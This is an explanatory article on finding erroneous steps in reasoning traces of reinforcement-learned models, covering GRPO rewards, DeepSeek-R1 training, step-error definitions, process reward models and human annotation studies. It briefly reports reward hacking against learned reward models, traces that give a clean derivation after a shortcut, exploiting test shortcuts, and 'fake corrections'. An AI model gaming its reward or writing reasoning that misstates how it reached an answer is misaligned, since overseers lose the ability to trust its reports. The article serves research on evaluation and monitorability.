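# Finding the wrong step in the reasoning traces of reinforcement-learned language models

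## Reasoning traces and why training leaves their steps unchecked

A large language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On hard problems, it tends to get more answers right if it first writes out its working, which is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. The trace may be four lines for a simple sum, or pages of algebra for a competition problem, with false starts and remarks like "wait, let me check that" before the answer at the end.

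The line of reasoning models that began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024 learned to write long traces through reinforcement learning. The models attempted many problems, and an automatic checker rewarded the attempts that ended in the right answer. It is unclear whether a reader can reliably find the first mistake in a trace by working through it from the top, as a teacher might mark a student's scratch paper. Part of the difficulty comes from training, because the checker assesses only the final answer.

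Marking a trace involves at least two tasks. Detection means deciding whether a trace contains an error or ends in a wrong answer. Localization means naming the step at which the error lies, a step being whatever unit the investigator has cut the trace into, such as a sentence, a paragraph or a line of code. Localization is usually much harder. A coin toss gets a yes-or-no verdict right half the time, while a blind guess among sixty sentences finds the one faulty sentence once in sixty tries. For detection, researchers often report the AUROC, which is the probability that a score ranks a random faulty trace above a random sound one. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. (What counts as a faulty step is itself in dispute.)

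An answer key cannot replace this kind of marking. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can reach a right answer by recalling a test question from its training data or by exploiting a shortcut in the test, and accuracy figures do not distinguish these cases from sound reasoning. They want evaluators to grade the trace itself, both for the validity of its steps and for its faithfulness, meaning how well what it says matches the computation that produced the answer. A trace can be valid but unfaithful, for example when a model settles on an answer by a shortcut and then writes a flawless derivation of it.

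### How a final-answer reward works

In each round of reinforcement learning with a final-answer reward, the model makes several attempts at a problem whose answer is known. The attempts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. A program compares the final answer in each attempt with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training then updates the model's parameters to make the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

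DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned through a version of this loop with the name group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. GRPO converts each trace's reward into an "advantage" by comparing it with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the question is "What is 15% of 80, plus 6?", to which the answer is 18, and the model samples four traces.

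| Trace | Working | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% of 80 is 8. 5% of 80 is 4. 8 + 4 = 12. 12 + 6 = 18. | 18 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 10% of 80 is 8. 5% of 80 is 5. 8 + 5 = 12. 12 + 6 = 18. | 18 | 1 | +1 |
| C | 10% of 80 is 8. 5% of 80 is 4. 8 + 4 = 12. 12 + 6 = 19. | 19 | 0 | −1 |
| D | 80 + 6 = 86. 15% of 86 is 12.9. | 12.9 | 0 | −1 |

The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, which gives the advantages in the last column. Trace B contains two false statements that cancel out, so it receives the same advantage as trace A, which has no errors.

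The update also raises the probability of each false statement in B. GRPO's training objective multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the whole trace's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that sampled it. The logarithm of a trace's probability is a sum over its tokens, so the update applies the same weight of +1 to every token in B. The false statement "5% of 80 is 5" is reinforced with the same weight as the true statement "10% of 80 is 8". In trace C, the three true statements lose probability along with the false one. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the model and penalizes drift from a reference copy, but neither depends on whether a step is true.

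The problem is less severe than a single group suggests. In most traces, "5% of 80 is 5" would lead to 13 and then to 19, so over many samples the statement appears mainly in failed attempts, and training makes it rarer. A final-answer reward discourages steps associated with a lower success rate, but not false steps that leave the success rate unchanged, such as a slip that later lines repair or a bad reason for choosing the right option. When every attempt at a problem succeeds, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group about which attempts contained bad reasoning.

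### The case of DeepSeek-R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe this kind of training in unusual detail. They first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with 16 traces per question over 10,400 training steps. Its reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for enclosing the reasoning between opening and closing markers. If all 16 traces have the markers, the format part raises every reward equally and does not affect the advantage.

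The training problems for DeepSeek-R1 show which problems an answer checker can and cannot grade. They included 26,000 mathematics questions and 22,000 multiple-choice science questions. Each science question had four to eight options, so a blind guess would earn the full reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time. Guo and colleagues left out mathematical proofs, in which the steps are the product, because it is difficult to tell whether a proof is correct.

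A process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a solution and not only its answer, could check the steps, but DeepSeek decided against using one for its reasoning tasks. Guo and colleagues had observed that learned reward models are vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training, in which the model being trained finds text that scores well without being good. Retraining the reward model would also have taken a lot of computing power. They preferred GRPO for a related reason to PPO, an older algorithm that needs a second model to predict the eventual reward from a half-finished trace. They note that early content in a long trace may later be "revised or contradicted", so the unfinished text is a poor guide to the outcome. Judging a single step in such a trace is difficult for the same reason.

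The training worked by its own measure. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces grew much longer, and words such as "mistake", "however" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent at first, occasional between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and common after step 8,000.

R1-Zero's traces were also hard to read, and some mixed English and Chinese within a single trace. DeepSeek fixed this in the released model, DeepSeek-R1, mostly by changing the style. It kept R1-Zero traces that had correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some in a natural conversational voice, and another DeepSeek model rewrote more the same way, with people checking the results. DeepSeek trained the model on these traces, then applied reinforcement learning again with an added reward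 equal to the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, that reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. For a later round of training, DeepSeek collected about 600,000 reasoning samples, keeping only correct responses and discarding traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

These filters mostly check the answer and the look of the text. The reasoning was partly checked where no fixed rule could check a response. In those cases, a DeepSeek model compared the response with a reference answer and was told to mark down major errors in key reasoning steps as well as wrong conclusions. The final stage of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness reward scored only the summary that follows the reasoning. The harmlessness reward also covered the reasoning, but scored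 it for dangerous content. None of these rewards scored whether individual steps were true.

The fluent first-person voice of an R1 trace is in good part a product decision. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that users find such traces more engaging, that the style "may elicit unwarranted trust", and that it mainly reflects heuristics engineered by DeepSeek. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that reading these tokens as thoughts at all creates false confidence, since training raises the odds of text that ends in a correct answer "with no guarantees of trace correctness". That is a fair description of the reward, but how often the steps are wrong has to be measured by experiment.

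### What makes a free-form trace hard to audit

One of the traces that DeepSeek used as training data shows the difficulties. In the problem, positive numbers a₁, …, aₙ add up to 17, and Sₙ is the smallest possible value of the sum of √((2k − 1)² + aₖ²). The task is to find the n for which Sₙ is a whole number. The trace's answer, n = 12, is correct (S₁₂ is 145).

The trace begins by treating each term as the hypotenuse of a right triangle, so that the sum is the length of a path from (0, 0) to (17, n²). This nearly solves the problem, because the shortest such path is a straight line of length √(n⁴ + 289). After a remark that the number of segments is fixed, which is true and no obstacle, the trace soon switches to calculus and reaches the same formula after a page of algebra. The calculus finds a point where the derivatives are zero but never shows that this point is a minimum. A doubt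 follows ("that seems too simplified"), then a list of checks, the first of which just asserts that the setup was correct. Near the end, 12 is justified as the only solution on the grounds that the question specifies a unique one, although the trace's own factoring of 289 had already ruled out every other candidate.

None of this makes the answer wrong. But someone marking the trace would have to decide whether the irrelevant objection is an error, whether the missing proof of a minimum is one, and whether a true claim with a weak reason counts against the trace when a good reason appears a few lines earlier.

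Longer traces contain more of these decisions. In that round of DeepSeek's training data, the mathematics samples average about 6,100 tokens and the coding samples about 7,400. *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's guide for programmers, gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem.

Those thousands of tokens in a free-form trace have no declared structure. DeepSeek's format reward required only a marker at each end of the reasoning. The model doesn't have to mark where each step begins or which earlier lines it depends on. A reader who finds a false equation must work out whether the error started there or earlier, and whether the final answer used the equation.

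Often it did not, because the model dropped that attempt or corrected it. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, measured how common this is. They had GPT-4o label 15,282 traces from 15 small open models, some of them reasoning models and the rest ordinary ones. Self-correction appeared in roughly 21–55% of the reasoning models' responses, depending on the test, compared with 3–15% for the ordinary models. Expressions of doubt appeared in 25–85%, compared with 4–28%.

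Voiced doubt is a weak signal even for detecting that a trace contains an error, let alone for locating it. Nyandwi and colleagues sampled eight traces for each of 250 mathematics problems from one small reasoning model and compared traces of the same problem with each other. Traces that voiced doubt were right as often as those that did not, while traces with a self-correction were right about 27 percentage points more often than those without one. A "wait" is therefore no reason to distrust the answer, and the model may have already corrected a mistake that is visible in the trace.

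The same team looked at mathematics traces in which GPT-4o had found at least one reasoning failure. The reasoning models still reached the right answer in 40.8% of these traces, and the ordinary models in 17.8%. On a test of logical reasoning, the figures were 11.1% for the reasoning models and 24.5% for the ordinary ones. These figures call for caution because GPT-4o saw the correct answer before it labelled each trace, which may have biased its judgment, and because one of the failure labels, "lucky guess", applies only to right answers. Still, the mathematics result fits the training reward, which does not penalize an error if the model recovers from it.

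Some errors can't be located in a trace because the trace omits the step that contains them. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used a Gemini model to grade traces from five reasoning models on two scales. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.2% for legibility and 98.1% for coverage, and the lowest of the five, Qwen3 235B, scored 97.3% and 95.3%. So the complaint that these traces are gibberish is wrong, at least for the models and hard test questions in that study.

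The exceptions matter for an auditor, though. Some DeepSeek-R1 traces lacked most of the required calculations. In some traces from GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the reasoning never mentioned or supported the solution the model then gave. Others were circular or too convoluted to follow easily. Emmons and colleagues also graded only traces that ended in a correct answer, and their legibility scale deliberately excludes the quality of the reasoning, so a confused trace can get full marks. High scores on these scales mean that a person can read the text, but don't show whether that person would notice the wrong step. The scales also don't measure faithfulness, which Emmons and colleagues consider impossible to measure directly while nobody can fully interpret a model's internal computation.

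### Who can read the raw text

All of this assumes that the auditor has the trace, which outsiders do not have for the leading closed models. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer's guide as it stood in November 2026, covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2 and states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Recent models return nothing readable by default, though a programmer can ask for a summary, which a different model writes. On several of these models, requests that try to elicit the internal reasoning in the ordinary response may be refused. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), a draft guide from Amazon's cloud business, the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, and summaries began with the Claude 4 models.

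OpenAI and Google have similar rules. According to the June 2026 version of its documentation, which covers GPT-5.5, OpenAI does not expose raw reasoning tokens and provides a summary only on request. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason. According to Google's guide to the Gemini 3 models, as of September 2026, programmers can switch on summaries of the model's raw thoughts, but the system outputs only the summaries.

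A summary of a trace is a poor substitute for the raw text when locating a wrong step, because it may hide an error or introduce one, and a reader who finds a false statement in it cannot tell whether the statement was in the trace. The raw text is available for models whose weights anyone can download, among them DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that the company's hosted models will not offer it "for the time being". Research on raw traces therefore relies heavily on open models and on the developers' own staff. Emmons and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, could grade the internal traces of Gemini 2.5, but the only OpenAI model in their comparison was gpt-oss.

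## What it means for a step to be wrong

Someone who has the raw text of a trace still has to decide what to look for. Take an invented problem that is small enough to check by hand. A shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens. It throws away 15 broken pens and packs the rest into bags of 9. How many bags does it fill? There are 96 pens, 81 of them are sound, and 81 / 9 = 9 bags. Suppose a model writes this:

1. 12 × 8 = 92.
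2. Let me check that: 80 + 16 = 96, so there are 96 pens.
3. So 96 pens go into bags.
4. 96 / 9 = 10, remainder 6.
5. The answer is 10 bags.

The answer is wrong, but it is not obvious which step to call wrong. Step 1 is false but doesn't affect the answer. Step 3 leaves out the broken pens. Step 4 is correct arithmetic on the wrong number, and step 5 commits the model to the wrong answer. Researchers use at least five definitions of a wrong step, and these give different results on this trace.

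### Errors that a reader can mark from the text

The simplest definition of the wrong step is the first false step, the earliest one that asserts something false. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) develops a careful version for marking physics solutions. It counts false claims about the problem, the physics or mathematics, and the trace's own earlier reasoning. In the pens trace, the first false step is step 1, even though step 2 corrects it.

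Under their rules, a model can try an approach, apply it correctly, find that it doesn't help and drop it without making an error, but a false claim made along the way is an error. A missing proof doesn't make a plausible claim false, although a skipped derivation counts as an error if the next step comes out wrong. By these rules, the DeepSeek training trace about the sum of square roots would have no errors in the awkward places described earlier, because its irrelevant objection was true and its missing proof of a minimum was only an omission.

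*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule, under which a step is also wrong if its conclusion does not follow from what came before. Moving from "the derivatives are zero here" to "this is the minimum" would arguably break that rule. So two careful markers could disagree about the DeepSeek trace even if both read it correctly.

An inherited error is a step that follows correctly from an earlier wrong step. Steps 4 and 5 of the pens trace are inherited errors, since nothing is wrong with them except that they rest on step 3. Conventions for labelling such steps differ:

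- Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, count a step as wrong if it builds on an error, and as right if it repairs the error or starts a sound new approach. They would mark steps 1, 3, 4 and 5 wrong and step 2 right.
- Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, label direct errors and propagated errors separately, which would make steps 1 and 3 direct and steps 4 and 5 propagated.
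- Jia and colleagues consider the correctness of a single step ill-defined once there is an error behind it. They label prefixes instead, a prefix being the whole trace up to a given point.

The same five lines therefore contain either four wrong steps or two, so error counts from different studies are hard to compare.

A plan is wrong when the model chooses the wrong calculation, even if it then carries out that calculation perfectly. The plan goes wrong at step 3, where the model should have subtracted 15. Step 3 as written also makes a false statement about the problem, which a reader might catch. But the model could have gone straight from "there are 96 pens" to "96 / 9 = 10, remainder 6". Every equation from step 2 on would then be true, and someone checking only the arithmetic would find no error after step 1. A reader would notice the missing subtraction only by going back to the question.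 Yang and colleagues taught their human annotators a similar distinction between operation errors, such as slips in calculation, and conceptual errors, such as misreading the problem or misapplying a formula.

None of these definitions identifies the step that caused the wrong answer. Yeadon and colleagues deliberately avoided that question because answering it would have required a second, less reliable judgement about how each step affected later ones.

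### Errors defined by how the model would continue

The remaining two definitions do address cause, or come closer to it, and they need access to the model as well as the text. The investigator cuts the trace off after some step and has the model write many fresh continuations, or rollouts, from that point. The share that end in the correct answer estimates the continuation value:

V_t = probability that a continuation sampled after step t ends in the correct answer

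V_0 is the value before any reasoning. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure the importance of a step by its advantage:

A = Q − V

Here V is the value just before the step, which averages over everything the model might write next, and Q is the value once the model has committed to this particular step. Q for step t is simply the value after step t, so the advantage of step t is V_t − V_(t−1). (GRPO's "advantage" is a different quantity.)

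Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, look instead for the point at which the trace stops being recoverable. They take the best value that the trace reaches at step t or at any later step:

V*_t = max(V_t, V_(t+1), …, V_T), where T is the last step

recovery-loss step = the first t for which V*_t ≤ 0.1

The table applies both definitions to the pens trace. The values of V are invented, and the other two columns follow from them.

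| After step | V | Advantage of the step | V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 0.90 | – | 0.92 |
| 1 (12 × 8 = 92) | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.92 |
| 2 (check gives 96) | 0.92 | +0.07 | 0.92 |
| 3 (96 pens go into bags) | 0.40 | −0.52 | 0.40 |
| 4 (96 / 9 = 10, remainder 6) | 0.15 | −0.25 | 0.15 |
| 5 (10 bags) | 0 | −0.15 | 0 |

The false multiplication lowers the value only slightly, because this imaginary model usually corrects it. Step 3, which contains the wrong plan, has the most negative advantage, but that match is partly luck. Suppose the model nearly always left out the broken pens, so that its chance of success was only 5% at the start. Step 3 could then lower the value by at most 0.05, although the mistake would be the same. Advantage compares a step with what the model would otherwise have done, so a habitual error has an advantage close to zero. Advantage can also be negative for a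 step that contains no new mistake. Step 4 is an example, because it makes the model less likely to return to the broken pens.

Only at step 5 does the model lose the ability to recover. After step 4, 15% of continuations still reach 9 bags, perhaps because a remainder of 6 makes the model reread the question. Taking the maximum estimated value over later steps keeps a temporary dip from counting as a loss. An older rule, which picks the first step with the lowest estimated value, can mistake such a dip for a loss, because with few rollouts an estimate of zero is common and the value can rise again afterwards. Subhnil and colleagues found that the two rules rarely chose the same step.

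The cut-off of 0.1 is a practical choice. Subhnil and colleagues ran at most 16 rollouts from each point, and one success in 16 is 0.0625, so a single lucky continuation is not enough for a trace to count as recoverable. In the pens trace, a cut-off of 0.2 would move the recovery-loss step from 5 to 4. Their steps are also coarse, because they merged paragraphs until each step had at least 400 tokens. The whole pens trace would fit inside one such step.

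In simple cases the definitions agree. Subhnil and colleagues give the example of a trace that sets up a valid approach, makes a sign error and then develops the wrong branch. The sign error is the recovery-loss step and would also be the first false step.

Many wrong traces have no recovery-loss step partway through. In a "capability gap", the value starts at or below 0.1 and stays there, so no step turned a recoverable trace into an unrecoverable one. In a "near miss", the trace remains recoverable at every point tested but still ends in a wrong answer. Capability gaps made up more than half of the wrong traces from the two Qwen3 models in the study.

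### The weakest-link assumption

Much of the work on locating errors treats a chain of reasoning as correct exactly when every step is correct. Jia and colleagues formalize this by labeling a prefix 1 if it contains an error and 0 if it doesn't. Any longer prefix contains the same error, so the labels never decrease as the trace grows, and the label of the whole trace is the maximum over its prefixes.

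This assumption is attractive because final answers are easy to check. If the assumption holds, every step before a right answer is correct, and a wrong answer means there is at least one bad step, which a process reward model can learn to find. Jia and colleagues trained such a model from final answers alone, without step labels.

The assumption is that one wrong step spoils the chain and that a chain of sound steps is sound. Backtracking is a problem for the first claim. If the model in the pens example had subtracted 15 at step 3, it would have reached the correct answer of 9 bags despite a false statement in its first line. Jia and colleagues limit their main analysis to reasoning without self-correction, and they concede in an appendix that the principle fails in its strict form when a later step can repair an earlier one.

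Jia and colleagues propose judging only the active derivation, which is what remains after removing everything the model has retracted. The pens trace would then be faulty after step 1, clean after step 2 replaces 92 with 96, and faulty again from step 3. This is a sensible remedy, but they offer it as a conceptual extension and did not test it. It also requires someone to decide which lines the model has retracted, and a free-form trace has no reliable markers of retraction.

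Lee and colleagues measured how often errors actually reach the answer. They collected 1,260 traces from five models on mathematics, science and debating questions. Gemini models cut the traces into pieces of about a sentence and linked each piece to the earlier ones it drew on. For the mathematics and science questions, another Gemini model judged whether each inference was correct. Across the three reasoning models (QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss), the erroneous steps divided as follows:

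| What became of the error | Share of erroneous steps |
|---|---|
| No link to the final answer | 79.6% |
| Linked to a correct final answer | 6.0% |
| Linked to a wrong final answer | 14.4% |

By these figures, when a reader finds a false step in a long trace, the answer usually did not depend on it. The exact shares are uncertain. When Lee and colleagues compared the automatic links with links drawn by people, the F1 score was only 0.646 (1 is perfect), and a missed link can make an error look unused when it was not. Still, many links would have to be missing to turn 14.4% into a majority. Other evidence also supports this finding, including the 24 of 237 physics solutions in which Yeadon and colleagues found a reasoning error despite a correct answer.

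However, models do not reliably correct their own errors. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that the reflection after a model's first candidate answer mostly confirmed that answer and rarely corrected it. *FoE* (2026) sorted models' responses to their earlier errors into true corrections, refusals to correct and fake corrections. It found that refusals and fake corrections replaced true corrections as the usual response when a model wrote further solutions after its first.

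These findings are easier to reconcile with the unused errors if most useful repair happens before the first answer. Lee and colleagues counted about 19 local checks per trace, made in the middle of a derivation, and about 6 checks of a finished answer. When a model explicitly replaced a statement during a local check, the replacement was correct 84% of the time, but the original was also correct 64% of the time. Models often withdraw statements that were right, so a reader cannot assume that the later of two conflicting lines is correct.

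Yang and colleagues tested how three existing process reward models handle repaired errors. They assembled two sets of solutions with correct final answers, one without errors and one with errors that the model that wrote the solution later fixed. They measured how often the reward models accepted the solutions in each set as correct.

| Reward model | No errors | Repaired errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
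| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

Yang and colleagues consider the drop a failure and attribute it to training data that does not cover what happens after the first error. Calling it a failure is fair if the task is to judge the solution as a whole. But a repaired solution still contains a false step, so a tool built to detect false steps should flag it.

### Sound steps that do not answer the question

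The second claim, that sound steps make a sound chain, is also false. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that require a model to combine facts from several passages. One question was which film's director was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. Qwen3-8B correctly found both directors in the supplied text, gave their birth years as 1960 and 1926, and concluded that the director of *Moonstruck* was born first. It then answered *Please Give*. None of its five steps is wrong, so a search for the first false step would find nothing.

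Chu and colleagues call a trace locally sound if the supplied evidence or the earlier steps support every substantive step. They call it globally sufficient if it works toward what the question asked for (alignment) and its claims, taken as true, establish the answer that the model submitted (closure). They were interested in the failure where a trace is locally sound but globally insufficient.

They sampled 1,300 questions from three public test sets and kept 866. For each of these, human screeners agreed, or an adjudicator ruled, that the passages supported a single answer and that it matched the answer key. Three models answered each question once, giving 2,598 responses. Two people marked each response independently. They judged the steps and the alignment before seeing the submitted answer, and saw the reference answer only at the end, so that a right or wrong answer could not influence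 how they judged the steps. The markers disagreed about something, or broke a consistency rule, in 31.7% of responses, and an adjudicator settled those.

Of the 2,598 responses, 313 were globally insufficient, and 145 of these (46.3%) had no unsound step. The 145 cases were 7.0% of all locally sound responses. They divided into three types:

- In 69 cases the trace established the correct answer and the model submitted a different one, as with the two films.
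- In 51 cases the trace pursued the wrong target. This is a wrong plan carried out without a single unsupported statement.
- In 25 cases the trace stopped short of establishing the correct answer or the submitted one.

The opposite mismatch was more common. In 371 responses, at least one step lacked support, but the trace addressed the question and its claims, if true, would have established the answer. Altogether, checking the steps and checking the whole trace gave different verdicts on about a fifth of the responses.

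Automatic checkers that compare claims with evidence are poorly suited to the 145 cases. Chu and colleagues tested three of them, each set to pass at least 95% of the reliable traces. The best caught 11.0% of the locally sound but insufficient traces, compared with 40.8% of the traces with an unsound step. A model judge that ignored the evidence and checked only whether the trace pursued the question's target caught 66.7% of the off-target cases. Another, which checked only whether the trace established the submitted answer, caught 56.5% of the cases where the model had switched answers.

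When Chu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on well-supported responses, accuracy and local soundness rose on average, but the rate of locally sound, globally insufficient responses also rose, from 5.4% to more than 10%. Their own training method, which separately rewards the links from evidence to step, from question to trace, and from trace to answer, brought the rate back down to 6.2%.

These rates don't carry over to the long traces of reasoning models. Chu and colleagues turned off the thinking mode of the two Qwen3 models, and the third model has none, so the traces were short numbered lists written on request. The film example still shows that a trace can fail without containing a wrong step.

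### Which definition suits which purpose

The first false step is the natural choice for proofreading. Finding it requires only the text and knowledge of the subject, and it doesn't depend on which model might continue the trace. The proofreader should keep reading after finding it, though, because correcting it may not change the answer, as with correcting 92 to 96 in the pens trace. A line-by-line reading can also miss wrong plans, which checking the trace against the question would catch, and switched answers, which checking the answer against the trace would catch.

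The choice is more contentious for training. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, argue that whether a step is correct is a fact about the reasoning and should not depend on which model continues it. Rollout values do depend on the model, since a strong one may correct a wrong step and so give it a high score, and a weak one may make a mistake after a correct step, which lowers that step's score. Yang and colleagues found that labels derived from two different models' rollouts agreed on only 79% of steps.

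A common shortcut makes matters worse by labelling a step correct if any one of, say, 8 rollouts succeeds. With the invented values above, step 3 of the pens trace would have a 98% chance of being labelled correct (1 − 0.6⁸), and step 4 would have a 73% chance. A process reward model trained on such labels would learn to score forgetting the broken pens as correct.

That is a strong objection to using rollouts to train an error-finder. It is much weaker when the goal is to make a particular model answer correctly more often, because then what that model would do next matters, and advantage measures this. However, harmless false statements are barely penalized, as under a final-answer reward. In the pens trace, "12 × 8 = 92" is penalized by only 0.05.

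Explaining why a model gave an answer means counting the rollouts that reach the same answer as the original trace, right or wrong. Du and colleagues mostly do this, and call the resulting measure self-advantage. If every failed continuation in the pens example ended in 10 bags, step 3 would have a self-advantage of +0.52, making it the main reason the model answered 10. The recovery-loss step is more useful for deciding what to do about a failure. If a trace has such a step, the model can restart from just before it. A fresh attempt may well succeed after a near miss but probably won't after a capability gap.

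Both uses require rollouts, and the wording of a step can be a poor substitute for them. In one geometry trace, Du and colleagues found two self-checks with almost the same wording, each beginning with "Alternatively" and discussing where an error might be. One did not change the model's chance of reaching its final answer, while the other raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

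## What human readers can tell from a trace

Most readers of a trace cannot run rollouts. They have only the question, the trace and their own knowledge of the subject, and two readers of the same trace may disagree about which step is wrong.

### How far annotators agree

In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) measured this disagreement while building REVEAL, a set of human-labelled traces. GPT-3 and two Google models wrote the traces, which predate reasoning models and average about 3.4 steps. Annotators judged whether a Wikipedia passage supported each stated fact (attribution) and whether each inference followed from the earlier steps (logic). After three pilot rounds, a pool of 13 annotators did nearly all of the labelling, with five people labelling each answer.

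The usual measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement score corrects for chance, meaning the agreement expected if annotators gave out the same labels in the same proportions but at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and random labelling gives about 0. Researchers generally treat scores above 0.8 as reliable. REVEAL's annotators reached 0.49 for attribution and 0.46 for logic.

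How often two annotators with an alpha of 0.46 disagree depends on how common errors are. Suppose 15% of inferences are wrong, about the share among REVEAL's settled labels. Two annotators who each marked 15% of steps wrong at random would disagree on 25.5% of steps (2 × 0.85 × 0.15), and two with an alpha of 0.46 would disagree on about 14%. Most of the agreement on the other 86% comes from steps that both people call correct. When one of them marks a step wrong, the other does so only about 54% of the time.

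Jacovi and colleagues set aside any answer that had a step on which fewer than three of the five annotators chose the same label. That removed 18% of the answers, even though they were short. Agreement may differ when the question is narrower, as when Yeadon and colleagues had physicists mark the first false step.

People agree much better about how a trace is structured. In a study by Lee and colleagues, two annotators worked separately on each of 31 traces from a preview version of QwQ, with about 68 pieces per trace. They labelled the role of every piece (a plan, an inference, a doubt and so on) and linked it to the earlier pieces it drew on. Agreement (alpha) was 0.89 for the roles and 0.92 for the links. The annotators were four of the paper's authors, who knew the scheme well, so other readers would probably agree less. Still, careful readers can agree on which sentence builds on which,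 even in a trace with backtracking. It is less clear that the model's computation follows the same links.

### Naming the sentence that the model used

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment, reported in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They recruited 80 native English speakers with university degrees, who each answered 50 multiple-choice questions about traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. Each question showed a grade-school mathematics problem and the trace up to a target sentence. Participants had to pick which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would make the model write a different target. As a hint, they also saw the beginning of what the model wrote instead.

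The answer key came from deleting sentences:

1. The model writes a trace with deterministic decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so that a rerun gives the same text.
2. Another model cuts the trace into sentences.
3. The researchers delete one earlier sentence, keep everything else before the target, and let the model write the next sentence again.
4. A model judge scores how close the new sentence is in meaning to the original target. A score of 2 or less out of 10 means that the deleted sentence influenced the target, and a score of 8 or more means that it did not. Levy and colleagues left out the cases in between.

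Each question had one influential sentence and three others, so guessing would score 25%. Participants averaged 29%, with individual scores ranging from 12% to 48%. A technical education, familiarity with reasoning traces and extra time on a question made no significant difference. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct only 40% of the time.

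Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen3's. The Qwen3 score is below chance, which suggests that people were following a rule that led them to the wrong sentence. One of the paper's examples shows what that rule might be. In the problem, James runs three 60 m sprints, three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The options include an earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 m, and "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Someone looking for content would choose the restatement, but the influential sentence was the filler. Without it, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find".

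One could also object, based on this example, that the deletion test measures wording more than reasoning. The question already gives the 60 m, so the model loses no information when the restatement is deleted. A sentence can state a fact that the model needs and still count as having no influence, because the same fact appears elsewhere.

Deterministic decoding makes this worse. If the model is 51% likely to check its work next and 49% likely to state its conclusion, deleting a sentence that shifts these figures by two points can flip the output, so the sentence counts as influential. Deleting another sentence might cut the probability of the next move from 99% to 60% without changing the output. One question in the test looks like the first case. The trace had just worked out that 16 discounted glasses cost $64, and the target was "Wait, is that right?" The influential sentence was "Okay,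 let's see.", seventeen sentences earlier. The arithmetic was already complete with or without that sentence, but without it the model went on to "Therefore, the total cost should be".

The model would probably not have written a trace with a sentence cut out, so its behaviour on that trace may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. The procedure also cannot test the sentence just before the target, which is often the most obvious premise, because a deterministic model would write that sentence again if it were cut.

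These are good reasons not to treat the 29% as a measure of how well people follow a model's arithmetic. But the participants knew they had to predict the effect of a deletion, had a hint, and could earn a bonus for a high score. If "Okay, let's see" does determine whether a model goes back to check its work, a reader who treats the trace as a chain of premises misses something that influences how it continues.

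Participants also answered some questions incorrectly when the influential sentence had real content. In a problem about sheep, the target multiplied Seattle's 20 sheep by 4, and the influential sentence was "Seattle has 20 sheep." Most participants chose the statement that Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, which the trace repeats just before the target. A fairer test would sample many continuations with and without a sentence, as resampling experiments do.

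Lee and colleagues found a similar mismatch by blocking the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measuring how much its predictions for later sentences changed. In QwQ's traces of competition mathematics, this measure predicted the links in the text little better than a rule that links each sentence to its nearest neighbours. Blocking attention is also an artificial intervention, so this result is only moderate support for Levy and colleagues, but it suggests that strong agreement among readers about a trace's structure is weak evidence about what the model used.

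### Spotting a false statement

Nobody in Levy and colleagues' experiment was looking for a mistake, and both models had solved every problem correctly, so the experiment did not test whether readers can find a false statement. In the pens trace, anyone who can multiply can see that 12 × 8 is not 92, but checking the arithmetic does not show whether the model used that line.

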